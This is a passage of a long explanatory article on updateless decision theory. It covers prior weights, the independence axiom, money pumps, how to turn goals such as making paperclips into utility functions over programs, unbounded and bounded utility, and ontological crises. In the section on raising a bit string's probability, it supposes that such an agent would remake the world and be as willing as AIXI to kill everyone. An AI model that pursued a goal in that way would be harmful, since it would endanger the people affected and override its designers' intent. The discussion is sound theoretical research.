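When U does split, an observer still cannot infer the weights from the agent's behaviour, because its choices depend only on the product of weight and utility. One example is the agent that gives both worlds a weight of 0.5 and counts each bar as 1. A second agent could give the worlds weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and count a bar as 0.625 in the first world and 2.5 in the second. For both agents, a bar in either world adds 0.5 to U, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Every policy therefore has the same score for both agents, and they make the same choices.

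One could settle the weights by assuming that a bar of chocolate is worth the same in every world. This extra assumption about the agent's values seems natural for chocolate, but the agent's choices cannot confirm it. Economists have the same difficulty when they try to infer beliefs from bets, because money may be worth more to someone in some circumstances than in others.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a framework in which different pairs of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences. Vladimir Nesov, who introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009 according to *Timeline of decision theory*, concludes from this that neither probability nor utility is more objective than the other. An agent still can't believe whatever it likes, because its preferences and utilities together determine which probabilities it can use.

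### What the weights measure

If behaviour cannot settle what a weight is, the question becomes one of interpretation. Dai listed four possibilities in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), and found something wrong with each:

| What exists | What a weight measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Belief that this world is the real one | Nobody knows anything about how one world came to be real |
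| All possible worlds | Belief that the agent is in this one | Before the first observation there is no reason to favour any world, yet the weights cannot all be equal |
| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real this world is | The degrees seem arbitrary, and nobody knows what sets them |
| All possible worlds | How much the agent cares about this one | The amounts seem arbitrary, though perhaps values may be |

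Equal weights are impossible if there are infinitely many worlds, because infinitely many equal numbers cannot add up to 1.

Dai thought throughout that arbitrariness was the main problem. Starting beliefs ought to describe total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. A universal prior, for example, depends on the choice of programming language. Dai argued that inheriting the missing information through genes wouldn't remove the problem, because people can trust what they inherited only to the extent that evolution resembles updating, which would need its own starting point.

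Dai leaned towards the reading on which weights measure caring, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admitted that this might only add another hard problem to specifying those values. The reading presupposes that all possible worlds exist. *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already proposed that a general theory assume by default a still larger collection, in which every mathematical structure is physically real, as the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed. Dai chose this default because nobody can rule it out.

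A commenter objected that if weights are a matter of caring, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste, and asked why people shouldn't put all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people don't care only about such worlds, and that they don't start to for the same reason they don't change their utility functions to make everything infinitely good. He asked whether the commenter, if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would spend all his money on lottery tickets. If not, Dai suggested, the commenter already cared more about simple worlds.

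The critic replied that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, so his memories showed that he lived in a simple world. But the same memories also occur in worlds that behave simply until today and in which wishful thinking starts to work tomorrow. The extra weight on the simple continuation therefore has to come from something other than his memories.

Dai's lottery test does not favour caring over believing, because someone who treats the weights as beliefs also leaves the lottery tickets alone. Counterfactual mugging separates the two readings better. A belief about which world is real ought to change when the coin lands heads, and it is then hard to say why the agent still counts the tails world. If the weight measures how much the agent cares about a world, seeing heads gives it no reason to stop counting the tails world.

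### Experiments without re-weighting

In 2012, a critic doubted that an updateless agent would run experiments. As a small example shows, the critic mistakenly assumed that an experiment rules out some possible worlds and so can only reduce the total value the agent is trying to increase.

Suppose two worlds weigh 0.5 each. In one, a prize worth 10 is behind the left door, and in the other, behind the right door. The agent may open only one door. If it opens the left door, it gets 10 in one world and nothing in the other, so U is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. For a fee of 1, it can first run a test that reveals where the prize is. The policy "run the test and open the door it indicates" yields 9 in both worlds, so U is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9. The agent therefore runs the test, and each world still weighs 0.5 after the result comes in.

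An imperfect test can still be worth its fee. If it indicates the correct door with probability q, following it is worth 10q − 1, which beats guessing when q is above 0.6. If q = 0.8 and the test indicates "left", then, ignoring the fee, opening the left door on that input adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to U, and opening the right door adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1. An agent that updated on the result would compare 8 with 2 and open the same door.

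These sums assume that U is a sum of separate terms, one for each world. An agent that wants the best result in any one world, and does not mind failure elsewhere, would value a guess at 10 and the test at 9, so it would guess without testing. An agent that values the product of the results in the two worlds would rate a guess at 10 × 0 = 0 and the test at 9 × 9 = 81. An agent with fixed weights can still want information, but how much it will give up to get it depends on how its preferences combine results across worlds.

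### The independence axiom and a single choice of policy

Even the agent that values the product multiplies U by probabilities from mathematical intuition and adds up the results. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies that step only if the agent's preferences satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Dai questioned this axiom before UDT, in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), which is about an agent that does not know where in the world it is, such as which of several copies it is.

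Suppose someone about to be copied must choose one of three boxes. The first holds an apple for each copy, the second an orange for each, and the third an apple for one copy and an orange for the other. If a coin toss gave a single person either an apple or an orange, they would eat only one fruit, so the toss could hardly be better than getting their favourite for certain. But with the mixed box, the two copies eat both fruits between them, so a person who likes variety could reasonably prefer it to either of the others, even though this preference violates the independence axiom.

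In March 2026, Dai recalled that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the axiom. He also credited Nesov with pointing out, in 2009, that the problem extends to more general kinds of uncertainty. UDT's utility function can represent preferences that violate the axiom, such as a preference for variety across worlds, because it is defined over the whole list of histories. In the original post, Dai kept expected utility for mathematical uncertainty but called it a "temporary placeholder". Seventeen years later, he wrote that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

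The usual defence of independence is that an agent that violates it can lose money and get nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes the general pattern, in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

Suppose an agent has an 11% chance of reaching a second stage and otherwise gets nothing. At the second stage, a safe ticket pays $1 million for certain, and a risky ticket has a 10-in-11 chance of paying $5 million. At the start, the safe ticket therefore offers an 11% chance of $1 million and the risky ticket a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people prefer the risky ticket. At the second stage, many would rather have the certain million. If an agent has both preferences and holds the safe ticket, it will pay a dollar at the start to swap it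 for the risky one. If it reaches the second stage, it will pay another dollar to swap back, which leaves it with its original ticket and $2 poorer.

The agent makes the second payment only because it has updated and no longer counts the 89% of cases in which it gets nothing. An updateless agent with the same initial preference adopts the policy "swap at the start and keep the risky ticket" and follows it, so it pays only once, for a swap it wanted.

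Nesov went further and argued that coherence gives an updateless agent no reason to have preferences in the form of expected utility. Such an agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so there is no other decision for it to be coherent with. Its starting beliefs fix the odds of a single lottery, and its choice of policy determines the prizes. Testing the agent for coherence would require asking what it would pick if most policies became unavailable just before it decided, a situation it never faces. Scott Garrabrant, another decision theorist, made a similar argument in 2022. Every argument for utility that he knew of relied on the assumption that an agent which observes something stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. He thought UDT could work with any complete ranking of lotteries and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest.

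*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post by Ihor, builds on Garrabrant's comment. It starts from the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows if an agent both carries out its plans every time and judges each later choice only by what is still possible. Ihor proposes keeping the first condition and dropping the second, as the philosopher Edward McClennen did in his theory of "resolute choice".

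Elliott Thornley replied with a dilemma from Gustafsson's book. If a resolute agent keeps the risky ticket while preferring the safe one, it acts against its own preferences. If it has stopped preferring the safe one, its preferences have changed, which does not defend the original ones. Ihor answered that the agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events and had not changed. That answer fits UDT, whose utility function counts the same worlds before and after an input arrives.

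Another commenter doubted that UDT violates independence at all, since an agent can break the axiom in its individual actions and still obey it when it chooses a policy. Counterfactual mugging supports this. The agent does better in the heads world alone by refusing to pay, and better across both worlds with a policy of paying. This reversal doesn't violate independence, because the axiom applies only to options that share a common part. The two policies share none, since the tails world contains $10,100 if the agent would pay and $100 if it would not.

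The discussion also returned to a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein, who imagined a perfect reasoner choosing a single plan covering every possible situation. Ihor grants that independence is almost trivially true for such a reasoner, but objects that real agents make decisions one after another over time. A commenter pointed out that agents following updateless theories also choose as if they were outside time. UDT1.1 does choose a complete plan before it receives any input, so it is hard to use in support of Ihor's objection.

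Nesov's argument seems to show that the threat of losing money cannot compel an agent that chooses only once to maximize expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* makes a related point about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which describes the preferences that expected utility can represent but does not show that agents with other preferences will choose badly. Neither point is a positive reason to abandon expected utility. The case for independence is better for mathematical uncertainty than for the boxes of fruit. A digit of π is either even or odd, so only one of the possible combinations of histories is the true one, and a taste for variety gives no reason to violate independence unless the agent also cares about what would have followed from false mathematics. Nesov thought that any decision theory needs some principle of coherence between actions, and he counted its absence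 as a flaw in pure updatelessness.

### The agent as a deontologist

People who accept the calculation in counterfactual mugging may still wonder how to understand an agent that gives up $100 after the coin lands heads. In 2010, McAllister described three ways to imagine the agent's point of view. It might regard all possible worlds as equally real and see itself as acting in all of them, which he took to be roughly Dai's view. It might believe that only one world is actual but still care about the others, and be glad that Omega paid out in a world that never happened. Or it might care only about doing the right thing in the actual world, where "right" means whatever scores highest on the function its designers built in.

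McAllister developed the last of these. A deontologist judges an act by whether it follows the right rule, whatever its consequences. On this reading, the agent pays Omega because paying is right, and it does not regret losing the $100. The weights in its function no longer express beliefs, since it may be certain that the tails world is impossible. McAllister also argued that Omega could never make the agent give up real utility, because whatever the agent did would turn out to have maximised it.

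Nesov first objected that the description omitted the purpose of U and did not amount to a decision theory. After some corrections, he and McAllister agreed on a narrower version that applies only when U splits into weights and separate utilities, because otherwise there are no weights to reinterpret. McAllister also stressed that he was offering a way to picture the agent, without claiming that anything was wrong with UDT or that the agent really thought this way.

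His claim that the agent cannot lose utility is too strong for an agent with limited knowledge. It could misjudge Omega's accuracy and refuse to pay when paying has the higher utility by its own function, and so do the wrong thing by its own standard. Reading the agent as a "deontologist" also changes less than it might seem to. The agent must still predict what each policy would lead to in every world program to find out which act is right, so it can still have a real-world goal in Dai's sense. A person watching it could not tell whether it wanted good results or wanted to do what its function rates highest.

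### The prior that somebody has to supply

The agent needs the weights before it can choose anything, whatever they mean. McAllister's version of UDT1.1 calculates the best policy without using any input, so the agent cannot use its first observations to learn which worlds matter. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who defends UDT, calls the need for a prior a real drawback of the theory.

Demski judges a decision theory by how well it does on a problem. The problem specifies the agent's current beliefs and available actions. This is enough for some theories that update, while others also need information about causes. UDT requires the agent's initial beliefs, which can't be determined from its current ones.

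Suppose two agents face Omega, which predicts perfectly, and both have just seen the coin land heads. One began with a weight of 0.5 on heads, and the other with 0.995. Paying costs $100 in the heads world and gains $10,000 in the tails world, so for an agent with a weight of w on heads, paying is worthwhile when 10,000 × (1 − w) > 100 × w, which means w must be below about 0.990. The first agent pays and the second refuses, although both are now certain the coin landed heads.

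UDT gives the best policy for any one problem whose true odds the agent knows from the start, but no single set of weights is best for every problem. If the coin lands heads 99.5% of the time, an agent that weights heads and tails equally still pays, and loses an average of $49.50 per game.

The prior must also specify which mathematical facts the agent takes for granted. If Omega uses a digit of π in place of the coin, an agent whose prior already includes that digit sees no other case in which it could gain, so it refuses to pay. An agent that starts out ignorant of the digit may pay, even if it could have worked out the digit before Omega arrived. Demski regards what the prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain, as one of the main philosophical problems for supporters of UDT. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, the introduction to a later series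 that builds partly on Dai's work, also begins by asking where priors come from.

Demski considers this a small drawback for idealised agents that already have a prior, such as AIXI, a theoretical design that uses a universal prior to predict its inputs. The drawback is much larger for an agent whose concepts change as it learns, because its designers would have to assign weights in advance to worlds that neither they nor the agent can yet describe. One possible remedy is to treat the prior as part of the agent's current state, so that it can change with the agent's concepts, but this would make the agent less strictly updateless.

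## Turning a goal such as making paperclips into preferences over programs

The controller's goal was easy to write down in the toy factory program because the program's execution history has a separate entry for the number of clips in the bin. The history of a program for the real universe would instead record something like the state of every quantum field at every point in space and time, so designers who wanted U to rise with the number of paperclips would have to specify which patterns in that record are paperclips. The *translation problem* is how to restate a goal held in everyday concepts as a utility function over execution histories. Dai conjectured that any goal of this kind can be restated as preferences over how programs run, but he treated a faithful translation as an open problem.

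Physics has no object called a paperclip, so people recognise paperclips by their shape, material and use, and they might disagree about one that is half unbent or too small to see. Even a precise definition in terms of atoms would fit only worlds that have atoms, and nobody knows which program describes our world. A participant in an early discussion of UDT objected to using histories of the universe because nobody will ever be certain of the true laws of physics. Dai replied that the agent doesn't need to know the laws if its preferences cover every possible program. But U must then assign values to histories from programs with unfamiliar kinds of matter, or with no matter or space at all. Dai added that U would need some compressed form, since a complete table of its values would be infinite.

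In *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, LessWrong contributor mlogan considers a utility function that equals 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. A utility function for Go is easy to write because the rules define every position, but "you have coffee" depends on an everyday understanding of "you" and "have" that nobody has formalised. Maximising paperclips is a common example of a careless goal that could lead an AI to do great harm, and mlogan points out that we don't know how to specify even that goal, at least in a form that supports proofs about what it means. Some of the difficulty comes from assigning utility to complete descriptions of a world, a requirement that *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects in favour of assigning utility to events.

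A designer could try to teach the agent to recognise paperclips in every possible world, or find a way to single out our own. In the 2012 discussion of real-world goals, a critic asked Dai for one utility function, about paperclips or anything else, that would make a UDT agent do something to our world. Dai guessed that he could find one fairly quickly if he had a working mathematical intuition, a computer powerful enough to experiment with, and no concern for safety. A proposal for such a function already existed.

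### Raising the probability of a bit string

*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2011, avoids looking for paperclips in execution histories. It relies instead on the universal prior, in which the probability of a string A is the total weight of the programs that print it:

P(A) = Σ 2^(−length of program)

The designer types a string A, which describes the shape of a paperclip, into a computer running a UDT agent. The agent's utility function is P(A), the probability of A under the prior, so it chooses the policy that makes A most probable.

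A UDT agent can treat the universal prior as depending on its choices, even though the prior is a fixed mathematical object. The agent already considers what the result of a calculation would be if it gave a different answer, as it does with Omega's prediction. Some of the programs in the sum simulate a universe that contains the agent, then print the data found at some place in that universe. Whether such a program prints A depends on what the agent does there, so the agent has a reason to put A in as many places as it can.

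Suppose a program that runs our universe takes 300 bits, and pointing to a certain memory chip and reading it out takes 100 more. If the chip contains A, this program adds 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ to P(A). A chip that takes only 80 bits to point to would add 2⁻³⁸⁰, about a million times as much. The agent therefore cares less about the number of copies of A than about the length of the program needed to find them. According to the post, an agent with an internet connection would remake our world so that it looked like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

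That could be very different from filling the world with steel paperclips. A program could obtain A by scanning a steel clip and encoding its shape, or by reading a file that contains A. If reading the file takes a shorter program, which it may, the agent would prefer filling memory chips with such files to making steel paperclips. The proposal ties UDT's preferences to the physical world, but possibly not to the goal the designer intended.

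A commenter objected that the quantum state of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored in it. Another answered that a fairly short program can turn one into the other. A third doubted this, and suspected that finding and interpreting the memory would often take more data than describing the universe and the string together. One participant proposed a test using Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that change by simple rules. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid, and the test was to run one for a while and then recover the contents of its memory from the raw grid.

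If the doubters are right, most of P(A) comes from programs that print A without simulating anything. The agent would still act, because those programs add the same amount under every policy, and only differences between policies affect its choice. However, the amount of code needed to locate and decode each copy would largely determine which parts of the world the agent tried to change.

The post compares the agent with AIXI, which tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. The agent would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone, but it probably wouldn't dismantle its own processor for the silicon or come to act as if nothing existed outside itself. It could also have goals that AIXI cannot. For example, if B is a string that describes a staple, the designer could ask the agent to minimise |P(A) − P(B)| and so keep paperclips and staples in balance across all possible worlds. An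 extra paperclip in one world would be good or bad depending on what the other worlds contain, so this utility function doesn't split into separate terms for each world.

The author called the idea scary because well-meaning people might use it. They could work out which strings describe a happy human brain, and ask an agent to make those strings more probable. The author thought this might work, and might even be better than an AI with no regard for people, but that it would lose many other human values. The author ends the post by asking anyone who invents a powerful mathematical intuition not to build "a paperclipper for human happiness".

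### The glider maximiser

Vanessa Kosoy tried a related approach in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). She began with a small artificial world in which the goal is well defined, then extended the goal to all other worlds.

Her small world is the Game of Life. Every cell in the grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Kosoy imagined an agent that lives inside the grid and wants gliders in V, the region it can influence. If h is a history of V, the agent's utility is:

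U(h) = Σ βᵗ × n(h, t)

The sum runs over all times t, and n(h, t) is the number of gliders in V at time t. The constant β lies between 0 and 1, so later gliders count for less. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so V grows slowly enough that the discounted sum is finite.

Kosoy then wanted to "release" the agent, so that it would look for gliders in any world and not assume that it lives in the Game of Life. She represented every possible universe as an infinite sequence of bits, x. A fixed code, f, matches each sequence with exactly one history of V, including histories that break the rules of the game. If h is the history that f matches with x, the extended utility function has this form:

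U(x) = Σ βᵗ × [g(h, t) − α × b(h, t)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g(h, t) | Gliders at time t, counting only cells that follow the rules of the Game of Life |
| b(h, t) | Cells that break the rules at time t |
| α | A positive constant that determines how much each broken cell costs |
| βᵗ | The discount for later times |

If α is 0.5, a moment with three gliders and two broken cells counts for 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 before the discount. The agent maximises the average of U(x) over all sequences, weighted by a version of the universal prior for infinite sequences.

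Suppose someone runs the Game of Life on a laptop in our universe. One program generates a description of the universe, and a second finds the laptop's memory in that description and writes out the cells in the order that f uses. Together they form a single program whose output contains the laptop's gliders, so this output has some weight in the average. The agent can affect the laptop, so it has a reason to keep the gliders going. It doesn't need a definition of a laptop, because the universal prior already includes every program that could find one.

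Doing the same for paperclips would require a complete artificial world that contains them. The toy factory program, with its wire, clips and bin, is one such world. But a released paperclip agent might then fill the real world with computers running the toy factory, since the simulated clips would be easier to decode than steel ones. This problem doesn't arise for gliders, because a glider on a laptop is as much a glider as any other. For human preferences, Kosoy suggested using the model of people, emotions and relationships that humans are born with or acquire as small children, though nobody has written such a model down. The agent would care about anything that a short program could decode into that model, including biological people and simulated brains.

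One commenter thought that recognising high-level objects in physics was most of the problem, and that Kosoy had hidden it in f. If f didn't recognise these objects, the universal prior would have to, and it would probably favour programs that describe physics over programs that use people's levels of description. Kosoy replied that f doesn't have to recognise anything. Any program that outputs our universe in a form f can read will count, though a longer decoding program has less weight. The commenter also worried about histories that match the Game of Life except for an occasional fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The formula can tolerate a few of these because the penalty for each broken cell is only α.

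The same commenter preferred to give the programs that predict the world access to a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life. A program that used this simulator would be shorter, and the designers could find the gliders by looking at how the program used it. But a program could instead include a slightly different simulator without becoming much longer. The commenter suggested making the ready-made simulator faster, or making it the only source of certain information, but admitted that both remedies had serious flaws.

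### How much depends on the encoding

The designers have to choose the code f. It could turn each 0 into a dead cell and each 1 into a live one, or the reverse, or it could base each cell on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Kosoy argued that the choice matters little. If the shortest program that converts one code into another has K bits, then changing the code changes the weight of any history by a factor of at most about 2^K.

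But for K = 100, that factor is about 10³⁰. Suppose an agent can get either one glider in one world or a billion in another, and that some code gives the two worlds equal weight. If a different code multiplied the first world's weight by 10³⁰, the agent would choose the one glider over the billion.

A commenter made this objection by comparing the agent's choices with ordinary prediction. When a program predicts a sequence of bits, a factor of 2^K is acceptable because it causes at most about K extra mistakes before the evidence corrects the program. Evidence cannot correct a utility function. The commenter added that one could design a code in which gliders appear only if the universe has some silly property, which would make the agent care about that property. A similar trick could make the agent respond to a particular observation with almost any simple but foolish action.

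Kosoy answered that the universal prior already has this weakness, since it depends on the choice of programming language. She argued that a code that made the agent do something silly would have to be about as complicated as a language that did the same. She also accepted that only the product of weight and utility is meaningful, so a change of language can be seen as a change in what the agent wants. Her reply shows that f adds no new kind of arbitrariness to the theory, but f doesn't reduce what was already there. Somebody still has to choose the code, and that choice is part of the agent's goal even if they think of it as a technical detail.

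The weights also affect how much the agent cares about the future. A program can run a universe, skip the first million steps, and print the rest, so that the discount starts from step one million. With β = 0.99, an event at that step is meant to count for only about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ as much as one at the start. But if specifying the new starting point takes 30 extra bits, the shifted copy has about a billionth of the original's weight, which is vastly more than 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. The agent will therefore care a great deal about the distant future, even if its designers wrote a goal that discounts it steeply.

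In the discussion of Kosoy's post, Dai doubted that the universal prior was the right measure of how much to care. It gives more weight to moments whose dates are easy to describe, and he saw no reason to value those moments more than others of similar age. Kosoy thought that some penalty for remote places was necessary, because otherwise minds that form by chance in vast empty space would dominate the calculation. Dai agreed that some penalty was needed, but disagreed with this one. He suggested that the prior might only set an upper limit on how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of reality.

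### Why very large worlds dominate

A goal that simply counts paperclips has a further problem. Short programs can produce enormous worlds, and the number of paperclips in a world can grow much faster than its weight shrinks. Suppose there is one world for each program length n, with weight 2⁻ⁿ and 4ⁿ paperclips:

| Length in bits | Weight | Paperclips | Weight × paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 million | 1,024 |
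| 20 | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 trillion | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | About 1 in 1 billion | About 10¹⁸ | About 1.07 billion |

A world of length n adds 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 2ⁿ to the total. The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite, and the agent cannot use it to compare policies. Leaving out all worlds longer than 30 bits would make the sum finite, but the ten longest remaining worlds would account for 99.9% of it. If our world were one of the shorter ones, the agent would sacrifice every paperclip in it for a tiny improvement in the longest.

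The critic in the 2012 discussion had this in mind when he said that a UDT agent might ignore our world and attend to imaginary beings in gigantic ones. He also pointed out that 4ⁿ is a modest growth rate here. The largest number of paperclips that an n-bit program can produce grows faster than any computable function.

Peter de Blanc proved a general result of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009). An agent exchanges actions and perceptions with an unknown environment, and its utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. It gives every environment that a computer could simulate at least some positive minimum probability, which a computer can calculate from the environment's description. De Blanc also assumed that utility is unbounded and that, for any number, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees more utility than that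 number. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded below as well as above, expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses B(n), the largest output of any of the first n programs on a list. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment in which the agent will have perceptions worth at least B(n). The environment's description comes from one of those n programs, so its probability is at least 1/r(n), where r is a function that a computer can calculate. No such function stays above B(n) forever, so B(n) is at least r(n) for infinitely many n. For each of these n, the environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot settle on a finite value. All these environments are consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, so gathering more evidence doesn't help.

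De Blanc thought his theorem's most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compared to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. UDT's utility function ranks execution histories, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the table above doesn't involve perceptions, and its sum still diverges. Kosoy gave a similar reason for avoiding unbounded utility functions in her own setting. If a computer can calculate such a function, its average under the universal prior will almost always diverge.

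### A ceiling on utility, and what it costs

De Blanc listed several ways out. The agent could consider fewer possible worlds, or have a utility function that no computer can calculate, but the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, which never rises above some fixed number. Kosoy assumed that U was bounded from the start. For N paperclips in a world, a designer might use:

u(N) = N / (N + 1,000,000)

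The first million clips raise u from 0 to 0.5, and no number of clips can bring it to 1. If U is the weighted sum of u over all worlds, and the weights add up to 1, then U never exceeds 1 and every policy has a finite expected utility.

But this agent no longer simply tries to make as many paperclips as possible. A guaranteed billion clips gives a u of about 0.999, so the agent would turn down that guarantee only for something better, and would reject a gamble with a 99.8% chance of more clips, however many, and a 0.2% chance of none. The designer also has to choose the scale, here a million clips, because the idea of a paperclip doesn't determine it.

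A less obvious drawback is that the value of a clip now depends on how many others exist. In a world with no paperclips, the first one adds about a millionth to u. In a world that already has a trillion, one more adds about 10⁻¹⁸, a trillion times less. A factory controller with this goal would need to estimate how many clips exist in distant galaxies before it could decide how hard to work. The designer could count only clips made in the factory, but U would then also have to identify the factory in the execution history.

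One commenter doubted that a person's utility could be bounded in a universe where they lived forever. Kosoy suggested giving T years of life a utility of 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ sets the timescale, and giving eternal life a utility of 2. This function is bounded, but every finite lifespan has a utility below 1, so eternal life always has more than twice the utility of any finite lifespan. The commenter liked the answer but still wondered whether numerical utilities were the right tool.

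An agent with a bounded utility function can still put off acting forever. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. It can always press the button later at no loss, so each delay seems reasonable, but if it always delays, it gets 0. Kosoy's remedy was to forbid goals in which the utility suddenly drops in the limit. In this example, pressing the button at step 10, 1,000 or 1,000,000 gives 1 each time, but these histories approach one in which the agent never presses it, which gives 0. Her rule would also exclude the goal of eventually making one paperclip, unless later paperclips were worth less.

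### When the agent's model changes

Kosoy's approach assumes that the agent's picture of all possible worlds is complete from the start. A more ordinary agent begins with a model that its programmers understand and later replaces it with a better one. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines what happens if the agent's utility function refers to things in the old model. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and when it learns quantum physics, it may find that its new model contains no clearly defined atoms. In this *ontological crisis*, the agent cannot make plans until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

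De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. The translation, φ, may be uncertain, so it gives a probability φ(o, s) that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The agent then rates a new state by the average utility of the old states it may correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o, s) × U_old(o)

To choose φ, de Blanc uses a second translation, from the old model to the new. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch for every action and observation, adds these up, and searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

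He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A search program found several solutions from random starting points, and the best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column adds a goal that de Blanc did not consider, standing in the third of the four places.

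| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder to interpret because old place 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, and these are different places in the new corridor. The method favours place 4, but nothing in the original goal shows that the designer meant this.

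De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and intended it to start the discussion. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the search becomes impractical when there are many. He also left open what to do if the agent's sensors change, or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths. Translating from quantum physics to paperclips would involve all these difficulties on a much larger scale.

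He suggested that in practice the programmer could write the utility function for one understandable model and have it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. UDT would need something like this. A UDT1.1 agent chooses its policy before it receives any input, so it cannot put off deciding what a paperclip is until it discovers quantum physics. It never has an ontological crisis while running, because its designers have to resolve every possible crisis in advance, including those caused by physics nobody has thought of yet.

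People seem to manage without doing this. Dai has suggested that people keep their everyday concepts and values when they learn physics, and use the new formulas only when these improve a prediction. A person can avoid burning a hand without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. This works while the everyday model remains roughly accurate, but an agent that can rearrange matter in unfamiliar ways may create situations that the everyday concepts don't cover.

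For human values, even the starting model is in dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody can express them as a mathematical utility function. It says people judge what is good or bad with many mechanisms, most of them implicit, that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write such a function by hand, but it doesn't prove that none exists, because the function could be very complicated. If the mechanisms produce conflicting judgments of the same outcome, however, no single function could agree with all of them. The goal of making paperclips avoids this problem, but translating it into preferences over programs is still unsolved.

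### Goals about computations, and concepts that carry over

Kosoy later took a different route with *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory she published in 2021. "Infra-Bayesian" means reasoning with sets of probability distributions, which the agent uses when it cannot settle on a single one. The agent's hypotheses jointly describe the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the physical world is running. The agent's utility depends on which programs run and what they output.

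A glider maximiser fits this framework well, because the Game of Life is a program and the agent can care about it wherever it runs. A goal about human minds also fits if a mind is a kind of computation. It is less clear which computation a steel paperclip performs, so a paperclip goal would first have to be restated in terms of computation. In this theory, running an additional program can never make an outcome worse, so an agent cannot have the goal of preventing some computation, such as a simulation of someone in pain.

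In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell studied when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They considered two agents that make the same predictions about observable data but explain the data with different hidden variables. They proved that a variable in one agent's model has a counterpart in the other's if each part of the data is enough to determine it and, once it is known, the parts provide no further information about one another. The design of the clips in a bin roughly meets these conditions, because either half of the bin is enough to work out the design, and for someone who knows the design, small flaws in one half provide no information about flaws in the other. If the second agent has hidden variables that also account for everything the two halves have in common, then those variables determine the design, even if the agent has no word for a paperclip.

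This gives some reason to hope that an AI's model of our world will contain something that matches our concept of a paperclip. But the proof requires the two agents to agree in their predictions, as two good models of the same world would. UDT's utility function must also rate the histories of programs that describe very different worlds, where there may be no shared predictions from which to recover the concept.

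## Other ways to give an AI an explicit goal about the world

Dai regarded UDT's utility function as only one way to give a machine a goal about the world, although in 2012 it seemed to him the most promising approach for a safe AI. In another exchange, he explained its appeal by comparing UDT with AIXI, which receives a numerical reward through an input channel. It is hard to change AIXI so that its reward equals the number of paperclips that, as far as the agent knows, exist in the world. Dai saw UDT as a step toward solving this problem.

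Other researchers have tried to give explicit goals about the world to agents that update in the ordinary way. Some of their utility functions depend only on what the agent observes, and some also depend on what it does. Others depend on a model of the world, or on separate events within it.

### Reward from an input channel

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and an observation, for which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the example of a camera image. AIXI treats every program that turns actions into observations and rewards as a possible environment. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has received so far, and uses the others to rate each plan for the remaining cycles, k to m:

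V(plan) = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (r_k + … + r_m)

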